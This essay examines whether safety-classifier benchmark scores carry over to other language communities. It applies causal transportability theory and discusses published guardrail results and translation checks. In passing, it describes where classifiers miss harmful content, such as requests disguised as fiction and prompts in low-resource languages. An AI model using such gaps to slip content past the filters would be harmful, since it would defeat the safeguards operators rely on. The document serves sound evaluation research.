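# When safety classifier evaluations transfer across language communities and when they fail

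## Safety classifiers, their benchmark scores and what a score claims

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Chatbot companies use classifiers to check what users type, what the chatbot answers, or both, and social platforms run similar models on posts and comments. Developers test a classifier on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labeled texts, and publish the score. Most of these benchmarks are in English, and many of the others are translations from English. The classifier's users may ask about different topics than the benchmark texts cover, word their requests differently, make harmful requests more or less often, and disagree with the benchmark's annotators about what counts as harmful. Whether the score still holds for them is a question of transportability, the term in epidemiology and causal inference for applying a result measured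 in one population (the source) to another (the target).

### What a classifier does

Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 12 billion parameters, has a typical design. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the operator gives the model a written policy, by default a list of fourteen categories from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, followed by the conversation. The input includes the chatbot's answer only when the operator wants that answer classified, and the user's prompt then stays in as context. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the content is unsafe, lists the violated categories.

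Behind such a verdict there is usually a number. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a small classifier from the French company Mistral AI that answers a yes/no question about a text, for example whether it promotes violence. The model assigns a raw value z to each of the two possible answers, and the safety score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

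which always lies between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text when s passes a threshold, here 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts and also flags more harmless ones. Sangameswaran, Preetham S and Lenin (2026), in *HaloGuard 1.0*, treat this trade-off as the central problem of guardrail design: a classifier that leans on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but blocks legitimate users, and a permissive one does the reverse.

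Several such models are in use. The Allen Institute for AI makes WildGuard, Google makes ShieldGemma, and PolyGuard builds on WildGuard's data to cover 17 languages (*Opir*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) introduced for English, Chinese and multilingual use, has a third label, "controversial", which the operator must decide whether to treat as safe or unsafe. Older versions remain in use alongside newer ones. *UniGuard* (2026), from October, still describes Llama Guard 3 as widely used, while *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), from November, cites Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety.

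### How a benchmark becomes a score

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines items from seven existing English benchmarks. Hu drew about 200 items from each, roughly half harmful and half harmless, because a model that flags everything would score well on a test with only harmful items. A fixed rule then converted each source's labels into "flag" or "do not flag". In BeaverTails, a set of prompts with responses, any of fourteen harm categories means "flag". In ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, people had rated toxicity from 1 to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 became "flag", 1 and 2 became "do not flag", and Hu dropped the 3s. Dropping them makes the test cleaner, but it also removes the borderline items, where a second community would be most likely to disagree with the first. To check the conversion, two language models relabelled 150 items, and both agreed closely with the rule (Cohen's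 kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87). This check tests whether the conversion was faithful to each source's policy, not whether people elsewhere would accept that policy.

To illustrate the standard measures, suppose a classifier processes 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless English prompts. It flags 900 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones.

- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that it flags: 900/1,000 = 0.90. Computer scientists also call this recall, and epidemiologists call it sensitivity.
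- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags: 50/1,000 = 0.05.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 900/950 = 0.947.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR: 2 × 0.947 × 0.90 / (0.947 + 0.90) = 0.923.

TPR is calculated only from harmful items and FPR only from harmless ones. Precision and F1 are calculated from both, so they also depend on the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. The benchmark's builder set the base rate here to 0.5. On a real platform, where harmful items are much rarer, the same classifier has lower precision.

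All four numbers depend on a single threshold, whereas average precision (AUPRC) summarizes performance across thresholds. To compute it, one sorts the items by score, lowers the threshold gradually from the top, and records precision and TPR at each step. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against TPR. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate, which is 0.5 here. The measure shows how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items, but not whether a threshold of 0.5, or any other, is sensible.

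F1 doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. On the same 2,000 prompts, a classifier with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.108 would also have an F1 of 0.923, but it would make half as many misses and more than twice as many false alarms. Real models differ far more. Among the general-purpose language models that Hu tested as moderators, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

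A TPR of 0.90, then, describes performance on 1,000 particular prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on such pass/fail proportions. They recommend calling the result an observed frequency and keeping the word "probability" for estimates that account for how often each kind of harm occurs in use. Only 34% of the benchmarks came with an explicit description of their blind spots, such as test items that models may already have seen in training.

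### Languages, countries and communities

Benchmarks sort their results by language, but a more useful unit is the language community, a group of people who share a language and the norms, topics and ways of speaking that go with it. One language may serve several communities, so a classifier can fail to transfer without any change of language. English speakers in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria differ in the slurs they know, the scams they meet, the laws they live under and the topics they find inflammatory. Sorting by country has a similar problem, since each of these countries has speakers of many languages. Many people also mix languages within a sentence, such as English with Hindi or Swahili, and a test set with only "English" and "Hindi" categories leaves out this mixed text.

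Published results rarely allow this distinction. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025, whose datasets covered 111 languages. They had to count Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language, and all regional varieties of English as another, because many papers do not specify the variety. Hu also reports no breakdown by dialect.

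The same review cites an earlier catalogue of safety datasets in which 78.5% were in English only. Among the datasets in studies that looked beyond English, 89.7% included at least one language from the best-resourced class, and 7.7% included one from the class with almost no digital text. Builders often produced the non-English items by machine-translating English benchmarks. The review covers language model safety in general, and 33 of its 42 studies judged a model's responses, while three judged prompts alone. Its count of 111 languages therefore overstates the evidence for a classifier that has to screen what users type in Hausa or Burmese.

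Classifier developers also test mostly in English. Calvi and colleagues compared their model with its rivals on thirteen text benchmarks, eleven of which are English-only. The other two are large. PolyGuard's test set has 29,240 items in 17 languages, and RTP-LX, a toxicity benchmark, has 42,239 in 28. Meta advises using English text in any prompt that includes an image and leaves developers to test other languages themselves.

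### Four claims that a score may support

People carry a benchmark score into a new community for different purposes, and each purpose needs a different claim to be true.

1. Level: the classifier will perform as well there as it did on the benchmark, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, say.
2. Ranking: the classifier that did best on the benchmark will do best there. This is enough for a buyer who has to pick one product.
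3. Gap: the difference between two languages on the benchmark is the difference that their speakers will meet. Anyone who asks whether a product protects people equally relies on this.
4. Threshold: the cut-off that gave an acceptable balance of misses and false alarms in English will give an acceptable balance there.

*Shieldstral* contains results that pull these claims apart. Calvi and colleagues ran ten classifiers on the two multilingual benchmarks and reported F1 for each language, for prompts and responses separately. Six of the ten are enough to show the pattern (F1 in percent):

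| Classifier | English prompts | Spanish prompts | Indonesian prompts | English responses | Indonesian responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.4 | 80.8 | 41.8 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 86.8 | 55.5 | 88.4 | 94.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 90.1 | 88.0 | 74.5 | 88.2 | 97.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 87.7 | 87.2 | 78.5 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 85.6 | 84.3 | 65.1 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
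| ShieldGemma | 52.0 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 58.3 | 80.6 |

WildGuard ties for first place on English prompts but scores almost fifty points lower on Indonesian ones, where it ranks ninth of ten, so neither its score nor its rank carries over. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scores almost the same in English and Spanish, but moves from sixth place to second because other classifiers' scores drop. PolyGuard-Qwen beats Qwen3Guard on prompts in every language listed, including Indonesian, where both lose more than fifteen points, so only their relative order carries over. ShieldGemma has one of the smallest gaps between English and Indonesian prompts, about seven points, but scores poorly on both. On responses, WildGuard's gap between the two languages is only 1.4 points, and the other five classifiers all score higher in Indonesian than in English, four by at least five points and ShieldGemma by 22.

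These differences can't be attributed to language alone. The two benchmarks cover different sets of languages, so the scores for different languages come from different mixes of test items. The Indonesian scores probably come only from RTP-LX, since Indonesian is not among PolyGuard's seventeen languages. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that many classifiers score 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX than on PolyGuard's prompts; WildGuard falls from 0.77 to 0.55. Part of WildGuard's steep drop in Indonesian may therefore be due to the test set rather than the language.

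The ranking of models can also change while their error rates stay the same. Hu computed a weighted total of each model's errors for different base rates of harmful content and different penalties for a miss. With misses and false alarms weighted equally, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest total. When at most 5% of the content was harmful, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest total, even though it misses more than half of harmful content, because false alarms then make up most of the total.

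The threshold needs separate evidence, because F1 cannot show whether a classifier has become worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones or just flags less often. Meta's tests of Llama Guard 4 give both error rates, published in the model card that NVIDIA refers its users to and in Hugging Face's launch post. The classifier flagged 69% of harmful items and 11% of harmless ones in English, but 43% and 3% on the multilingual test. Both flag rates fell, as expected if the classifier gives lower scores in other languages while the threshold stays the same. In that case, lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed items but also cause more false alarms. The figures do not prove this explanation, because the multilingual items may simply differ from the English ones.

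With the example classifier, one claim can hold in a new community while another fails. Suppose every item there, harmful or harmless, gets a somewhat lower score than its English counterpart, and the unchanged threshold now yields a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.01. F1 on a balanced test drops from 0.923 to 0.819. But the items are still in the same order, so average precision does not change, and a lower threshold restores the original rates of 0.90 and 0.05 exactly. Conversely, both rates may carry over and the English threshold still be unsuitable, because the new operator has fewer human reviewers to sort out false alarms, or because harmful prompts are so rare that most flags are wrong.

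### What benchmark developers know about external validity

External validity is the older term for this property, meaning that a result holds outside the setting of the study. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. The interviewees acknowledged that the mix of harmful content changes, and three expected the meaning of "safety" to shift between contexts as well as over time. One pointed out that the stereotypes a Western benchmark covers may not be the ones that matter elsewhere. But the interviewees worried more about test items leaking into training data and about benchmarks on which every model scores near the top.

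Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. The others had not revised theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing cost and a lack of incentive. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but heard nothing after releasing it, and said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". For their own safety evaluations, the interviewees in industry relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. These sources come from the population that the product serves.

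The sample was five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own network, so it cannot show how common any of this is. They built tests for generative systems in general, not specifically for classifiers. Their account does fit the published classifier results, though. Logs and complaints from the new community would reveal a failed transfer, but companies hold this data and, as Li and colleagues note, rarely share it.

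## The conditions for carrying a result to a new population

The benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed could name reasons why a score might not hold elsewhere, but an operator can't determine from those reasons when it does hold. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this the difference between threats and licensing assumptions. A threat is an explanation of what may go wrong when applying a result in a new place. A licensing assumption is a condition that, if true, guarantees the result holds there, perhaps after a correction.

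The literature on external validity consisted mostly of threats, or ways a result might fail to hold in a new population. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest two reasons why researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". First, citing threats looks prudent, while a researcher who looks for assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere risks seeming to endorse them. The more explicit an assumption is, the more easily critics think of cases where it fails. Second, researchers can describe threats in plain English with a few familiar examples, but they need a formal language to state assumptions about what a population is and how two populations differ.

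Classifier documentation has the same gap. Meta warns users to test other languages themselves but does not say when the English result would carry over. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that regulators address this gap by asking for explicit boundaries for each performance claim, including the languages it covers, and evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries.

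### Selection diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from variable A to variable B means that A helps to determine B. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value from the variables pointing to it and from chance. A selection diagram adds nodes labelled S, with an arrow from an S node to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the source and target populations. Where no S node points to a variable, the analyst makes the licensing assumption that its mechanism is the same in both populations. If S nodes point to every variable, the analyst has no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism and cannot carry any result from one to the other.

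Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York City. In the simplest version, the researchers estimate the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y in every age group z, and New Yorkers are on average older. If an S node points only to age, people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The effect in New York is then the age-specific effect from Los Angeles, averaged over New York's ages:

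P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z).

Here P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it. This transport formula combines an experiment in one city with a count of ages in the other. Suppose the treatment helps 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If 70% of patients in Los Angeles and 40% in New York are young, the treatment helps 51% of patients in Los Angeles and 42% in New York.

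Now suppose that neither study recorded age, and that z is language proficiency, which has no effect on the treatment or the outcome but varies with age. The researchers find that proficiency differs between the cities. One possible reason is that the ages are the same but New Yorkers acquire their language skills earlier. In that case the difference is irrelevant, and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged:

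P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)).

The other possible reason is that New Yorkers have a different mix of ages. Then the result may be wrong if it is carried over unchanged, because age affects how people respond. Even the result for a single skill level may be wrong, since a New Yorker and an Angeleno at that level are probably not the same age.

The researchers can't tell from the measured data which reason is correct, even with a larger sample. Any data on treatment, outcome and proficiency that fit the proxy explanation also fit the one in which z is age and matters in itself, yet the two lead to different formulas. To choose between them, the researchers have to know something about how the difference arose, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion and not a statistical one.

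In their third example, z lies on the path from treatment to outcome, as cholesterol level does between a drug and heart disease. The populations differ in how strongly the drug changes z. Averaging over New York's overall distribution of z would be a mistake, because the treatment itself changes that distribution. If nothing unmeasured influences both the treatment and z, the right weights are the values of z among New Yorkers who take the treatment:

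P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x).

More complicated diagrams require longer derivations. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds the transport formula for a causal effect whenever one exists, but someone who knows both populations still has to supply the diagram.

### From treatment effects to error rates

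The theory of causal transportability was built for trials, and one may doubt that it applies to a benchmark score, which is not the effect of a treatment. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes the theory as giving stronger formal results for a narrower kind of inference than most people draw from a benchmark. The doubt is partly justified for the later steps of that broader inference, because a correct error rate for a new community does not show what human reviewers there will do with the classifier's flags, or whether users will be safer.

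For the error rate itself the objection fails. An error rate depends only on how often each combination of text, label and verdict occurs, and a selection diagram shows which parts of that distribution stay fixed. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, apply selection diagrams to exactly this quantity. They constructed an example with two source populations, a target population and three classifiers that use different features:

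- The first relies partly on a feature whose mechanism changes. It is wrong in 1% and 4% of cases in the two sources, but in 49% in the target.
- The second uses only direct causes of the label and is wrong in 20% of cases everywhere.
- The third uses a consequence of the label whose mechanism stays the same. Its error rates are 3%, 5% and 4%.

So the classifier that performs best in both sources performs worst in the target, and no test on the sources alone would reveal this. When the source data and the diagram do not determine the target error rate, Jalaldoust and colleagues calculate an upper bound, the highest rate consistent with both.

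An operator often has labelled items from the source and only unlabelled ones from the target. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, give two conditions under which this is enough to calculate a model's performance in the target:

1. Same outcome given the covariates. Among items with the same features x, the harmful share is the same in both populations.
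2. Overlap, also called positivity. Every combination of features found in the target can also occur in the source data.

If both hold, the calculation resembles the formula for age:

error rate in the target = Σ_x (source error rate among items with features x) × P*(x).

The conditions concern the populations, so the formula works whether or not the classifier models harmfulness correctly.

Steingrimsson and colleagues also explain why an unadjusted score misleads even when the first condition holds. They call a characteristic of items a prediction error modifier if the model's error varies with it. Suppose that half of a benchmark's harmful prompts are blunt and half disguise the request as fiction, and that a classifier catches 98% of the blunt ones and 82% of the disguised ones. Its TPR is 0.90. In a community where four in five harmful prompts are disguised, its TPR falls to 0.2 × 0.98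 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.85 because disguise is a prediction error modifier, even though the classifier still catches the same share of each kind. A difference in a characteristic that does not modify the error, such as the names of the cities in the prompts, would leave the score unchanged.

### A selection diagram for a guardrail

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025) offers a model for such a diagram. In its graph, a writer's motivation, target and style produce a post, and the platform and its social context influence all three. The label depends on the writer's true motivation and on that context.

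A diagram of a guardrail needs five elements: the person's language community, their intent, the text, the annotator's label and the classifier's output. The intent, which may be harmless or one of several harmful kinds, leads to the text, so an arrow runs from intent to text. Arrows also run from text to label, because an annotator applies a policy to label the text, and from text to output, because the classifier processes the same text. The community influences the intent, the wording and the annotator's judgment. Since the community differs between source and target, S nodes replace it in the diagram.

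Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, name the kinds of difference that an S node can produce. They wrote about scans and diagnoses, but their types also fit text:

- Prevalence shift: an S node on intent changes the base rate, while harmful items look as before, and so do harmless ones. In medicine, the disease is more common but causes the same symptoms.
- Covariate shift, which Castro and colleagues call population shift: the mix of prompts changes because people have other purposes or other topics, but a given prompt keeps its label.
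- Manifestation shift: an S node on text changes how people express the same kind of harm, for instance through a local euphemism for a drug.
- Annotation shift: an S node on the label changes what annotators count as harmful. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adds local guidelines for sensitive topics to its safety rubric, so a text could get a different label there than under a general policy.
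- Acquisition shift: the same underlying thing reaches the model in another form. Hospitals produce it by using different scanners. For text, machine translation and speech transcription have a similar effect.

If the operator keeps the same model, policy text and threshold, no S node points to the classifier's output. The same text then gets the same score in Kano as in London, apart from any randomness in how the model generates its answer. Any change in the error rates must therefore come from the texts or the labels. If the operator rewrites the policy for the new market, an S node points to the output as well.

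Some differences come from the benchmark builder's choices rather than from the community. Castro and colleagues treat this as sample selection. Balancing the classes, as Hu did, creates a prevalence shift even if the benchmark and the users belong to the same community. Builders of curated benchmarks often select examples by both text and label, which can create associations that exist in neither population. Builders also select annotators, sometimes unintentionally. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the example of English proficiency, which may affect both who drops out of a rating study and how people rate.

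This diagram has the same proxy problem as the Los Angeles and New York example. Suppose that a classifier misses more long prompts than short ones, but only because long prompts tend to hide a request inside a story. If prompts in the new community are shorter, the right correction depends on why. TPR should rise if people are telling fewer stories, because the mix of prompts has changed, but not if they are typing the same stories more briefly on phones. Counts of length, label and output alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

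### Which metrics survive which shift

Under a pure prevalence shift, the distribution of texts among harmful items stays the same, and so does the distribution among harmless ones. TPR and FPR each depend on only one of these distributions, so both carry over. Precision also depends on the base rate π:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, precision is 0.947 when half of the items are harmful and 0.27 when 2% are. The operator can calculate this change from the new base rate, without new labels. Average precision changes too. But two classifiers keep the same ranking by precision, because at any given base rate precision depends only on the ratio of TPR to FPR.

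Under covariate shift, TPR and FPR can both change because the mix of items within each class changes, as with the blunt and disguised prompts above. The operator has to reweight the benchmark items so that their mix matches a sample of the new community's texts. This works only if there is overlap and the benchmark's builder did not violate the first condition. If the builder picked equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the harmful share among, say, medical questions is an artefact of that choice, and precision calculated from it will be wrong even after reweighting by topic.

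Under manifestation shift, harmful texts are worded differently in the new population. The classifier may catch the new wording or miss it, and its results on the old wording are not enough to tell which. Castro and colleagues conclude that correcting for this shift is impossible without strong assumptions about the form of the change. The operator therefore needs labelled texts from the new community.

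Annotation shift can change a classifier's scores even when the texts stay the same. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Suppose annotators in a second community agree with all the labels except those of 200 "harmless" prompts, which they consider harmful, perhaps because the prompts insult a local religious figure. The classifier had flagged ten of these. It now flags 910 of 1,200 harmful prompts, so TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.76. FPR stays at 0.05, since it flags 40 of the remaining 800 harmless prompts, and precision rises slightly, to 0.96. Relabeling can change all three measures, but it can't change the share of all prompts that the classifier flags.

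| Pure shift | What changes | TPR and FPR | Precision and average precision | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | The base rate | Carry over | Recalculate | The new base rate |
| Covariate shift, with overlap | The mix of prompts | Reweight | Reweight | Unlabelled texts from the new community |
| Manifestation shift | How people express a harm | Unknown | Unknown | New texts with labels |
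| Annotation shift | Which texts count as harmful | Unknown | Unknown | New labels, which may be for the old texts |

Pure shifts are idealizations, and medical experience suggests that assuming a pure prevalence shift is especially optimistic. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that sensitivity and specificity (one minus the FPR) usually vary with prevalence. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and tests make most of their mistakes on patients near the cut-off. When a disease becomes more common, the share of patients near the cut-off generally changes. A review of 23 meta-analyses found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them.

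Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. A study that compares hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic finds 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. A study in the general population finds 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity. If 10% of a doctor's patients have the infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected by the first study's figures and a 50% chance by the second's.

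Many safety benchmarks resemble the hospital study because they consist of blatantly harmful prompts and plainly innocent ones. Hu produces the same split by removing the ToxiGen items with middling toxicity ratings. Real users write many prompts that fall between these extremes, such as a question about the lethal dose of a medicine. The benchmark's TPR and FPR may therefore not hold even for English speakers, and correcting only the base rate would leave part of the error in place.

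### Whether the text or the label comes first

The first row of the table also depends on what a safety label represents, which is disputed. One view is that the label represents the writer's intent, which caused the text as a disease causes symptoms. Predicting intent from text is then anticausal, because it infers a cause from its effect. The other view is that the label is an annotator's reading of the finished text, so the text causes the label and prediction runs in the causal direction.

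Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the input beforehand. Changing a word in a stored prompt may change the annotator's label, but it can't change what the writer wanted. By this test, annotators' labels are effects of the text. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also treats text as the cause of the label when people annotate existing text, but it classifies predicting the sentiment of a review as anticausal. Some tasks are mixed or have no clear direction. Zhao and colleagues take the opposite view for hate speech, treating true motivation as a cause of the label.

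van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out what depends on the answer. He compares discrimination, meaning measures such as TPR and FPR, with calibration, which holds if, for example, 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Suppose that the two populations differ only in the distribution of whichever variable comes first. In an anticausal task, TPR and FPR survive and calibration does not. In a causal task, calibration survives, provided that the scores were right for every kind of item and not just on average, but TPR and FPR do not. If a third factor influences both text and label, neither survives. Zhao and colleagues' graph contains such a factor, the social context.

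Van Amsterdam tested part of this on 1,170 external validations of heart disease models. The prediction was that discrimination would vary more between settings for models that forecast an outcome, a mostly causal task, than for models that diagnose a present disease. It did, with about eight times the variance. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data did not allow a comparison of calibration.

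For guardrails, the dispute can be settled for each dataset by checking whether the text or the label came first. When annotators rate existing texts, the text comes first, and an operator has no general reason to expect TPR and FPR to carry over when people's purposes change. The label comes first when a builder chooses a harm category and then has someone write a prompt for it. *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset in ten African languages, was built roughly this way, with safety categories and scenarios created before the safe and unsafe prompts were generated. A benchmark that mixes both procedures has no single causal direction. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) therefore recommends that dataset builders record the direction when they collect the data.

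The assumed causal direction between text and label also determines how a shift is classified. If the label stands for intent, a new euphemism is a manifestation shift. If the label is a reading of the text and annotators everywhere would read the euphemism the same way, it is a covariate shift, which reweighting can correct as long as the benchmark contains the euphemism. If the benchmark does not contain it, overlap fails and the operator needs new labelled texts, whichever way the label is defined.

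### A text in a new language has no counterpart in the source

This is the usual situation between languages. An English benchmark contains no Hausa text, so if the features x are the words themselves, the second of Steingrimsson and colleagues' conditions fails for every item, and the transport formula has no source error rate to weight. Adding English items doesn't help, because, as Jalaldoust and colleagues point out, larger source samples cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. Reynolds compares the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction, in which the same observations support incompatible predictions. A perfect English score is equally consistent with a classifier that detects harmful requests in any language and one that detects them only in English.

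Earlier work on language processing tried to measure the distance between two sets of texts instead of stating conditions for transfer. In *Switching Contexts*, Marshall, Thayaparan and colleagues (2021) define transportability as a system's performance in a new domain divided by its performance in the original one. They trained three systems to recognize names of people, places and organizations in one collection of texts, then applied them to Wikipedia and Twitter. The best system, ELMo, had an F1 of 93.8 on the original test set, 79.4 on Wikipedia and 58.1 on Twitter, which gives ratios of 0.85 and 0.62. For another system, SpaCy, the ratios were 0.59 and 0.30.

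The ratio can be calculated only after someone has labelled data in the new domain. To predict transfer beforehand, Marshall and colleagues propose measures of similarity between domains. The simplest is the share of the new domain's vocabulary that is missing from the old one. Because English and Hausa have few words in common, this share is close to 100% whether or not the classifier works in Hausa. A high ratio also does not always mean that a classifier works well. Marshall and colleagues note that a system that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly transportable. A guardrail that flags every prompt, for example, would have a TPR of 1 in any language.

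To restore overlap, one has to describe items by features that exist in both languages. Candidates are the type of harm, how directly the writer asks, and the register, such as formal prose or slang. A blunt, informal request for help with a scam can occur in English and in Hausa. Write z for such a description. The operator then has to assume that within each z the classifier's error rates are equal across the two languages:

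P*(flag | harmful, z) = P(flag | harmful, z),

and likewise for harmless items. If so, the TPR in Hausa is the English TPR for each z, weighted by how common that z is among harmful Hausa prompts. These weights are harder to obtain than in the New York example, since one can count ages without knowing anyone's outcome, but counting types of harmful prompts requires knowing which prompts are harmful.

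Language itself cannot be one of the features, because the covariates used for adjustment must not include any that separate the study sample from the target population, such as location when moving a result between states (Degtiar and Rose, 2021, *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*). The equality above is therefore the claim that language is not a prediction error modifier once z is fixed. The guardrail diagram doesn't support this claim, because the classifier processes the text, and the S node on text remains even when intent, harm type and register are the same. The claim needs separate evidence about how the particular classifier handles the particular language.

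A safety classifier's English results could plausibly carry over to Hausa if the model has learned to represent a Hausa sentence and its English translation in nearly the same way. This is much less plausible if its safety training was mostly in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* makes the general point that a guardrail model may be able to reason in a language and still perform poorly in it, because its training never taught it to distinguish safe from unsafe content in that language.

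*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on a closely related assumption, though it studies chatbots that refuse harmful requests rather than separate classifiers. Its statistical model uses the chatbot's general robustness, the prompt's difficulty and the language's overall difficulty to predict whether a reply will be safe. Some prompts were harder in particular languages than these three factors alone would predict. Test designers call this differential item functioning, meaning that an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. The affected prompts clustered in categories such as theft and weapons and in languages with less digital text. Severe mistranslations explained some of the extreme cases, and native speakers traced others to concepts that did not fit the culture even where the translation was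 perfect.

The clustering is a reason to include harm type in z, but the cases that native speakers identified show that harm type alone is too coarse. A more detailed description makes it more plausible that error rates are equal across the two languages, but less plausible that the items overlap. "Fraud" occurs in every language, but a scam that depends on a particular Nigerian payment service may not occur in any English benchmark. If the description is too detailed, the Hausa items again have no English counterparts. If it is coarser, the operator averages over items that the classifier may treat differently.

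An operator with labelled Hausa prompts could check the assumption, for example by using *AfriGuard* to compare a classifier's error rates in Hausa and English within each harm type. The dataset cannot supply the weights, however. Its prompts come from a list of scenarios and a pipeline that includes translation, so their frequencies reflect the dataset's design rather than what Hausa speakers ask.

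## Experiments that put the same prompts into several languages

An operator can test whether a classifier's error rates are equal in two languages by giving it the same prompts in both. Developers usually build such a parallel benchmark by translating labelled English prompts and copying each label to the translation. In a Hausa version, for example, every prompt has an English counterpart with the same harm type, directness and label. If a classifier's true positive rate is 0.90 on the English prompts and 0.82 on the Hausa ones, the drop must come from the language or the translation, because the two sets have the same mix of topics and the same base rate.

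The pairs also show which prompts the classifier catches in each language, which the two rates do not. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts in both English and Hausa. These may be the same 900, or the classifier may miss 60 of the English 900 in Hausa and catch 60 others that it missed in English. In the second case, the rates are equal only for this mix of prompts, and a community that often makes the kinds of request the classifier misses in Hausa will get a lower TPR. Classifier developers mostly publish one average per language, which hides these differences.

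### Whether a translation keeps its label

Copying the English label is valid only if the translation still makes the same request. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) checked this by hand. GPT-4o translated an English test set into 16 languages by drafting a translation, listing likely errors and revising the draft. For 50 items per language, taken from both training and test data, three bilingual annotators rated the translation from 0 to 100 and labelled both versions as harmful or safe. Ratings averaged 81, ranging from 76 for Japanese to 85 for Hindi. The majority labels for the two versions almost always matched. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.94, and only Japanese, at 0.76, was below 0.9.

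The annotators agreed much less with one another. Their alpha for the translated items ranged from 0.33 to 0.48 across languages, so labels depended far more on who labelled a prompt than on which version they read. However, the same people labelled both versions, which encourages consistent answers. The researchers also selected annotators for fluency, not community membership. Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai were among the 16 languages, but only ten of the 191 annotators described themselves as Asian. Bilingual readers evidently recognize the same request in both versions, but these results don't show whether people in Japan or Thailand would give it the same label.

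MultiJail, a widely used benchmark, consists of 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. The raters judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66 (11% in total). Some errors removed the harm, so the label "harmful" no longer fits those prompts. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and in another prompt "drugs" became "medicine".

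Automatic filters can remove some of these errors. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes one that NVIDIA used to build safety data in nine languages. A program translates each prompt back into English, and an English classifier labels both the original and the result. If the labels differ, the researchers drop the prompt. In their example, a question about picking a lock came back from Hindi as a question about opening it, and the label changed from unsafe to safe. The filter also discards good translations when the error occurs in the translation back into English. It probably removes slang and idioms more often than plain wording, so a test set cleaned this way would contain less of the language people use with friends or on their phones.

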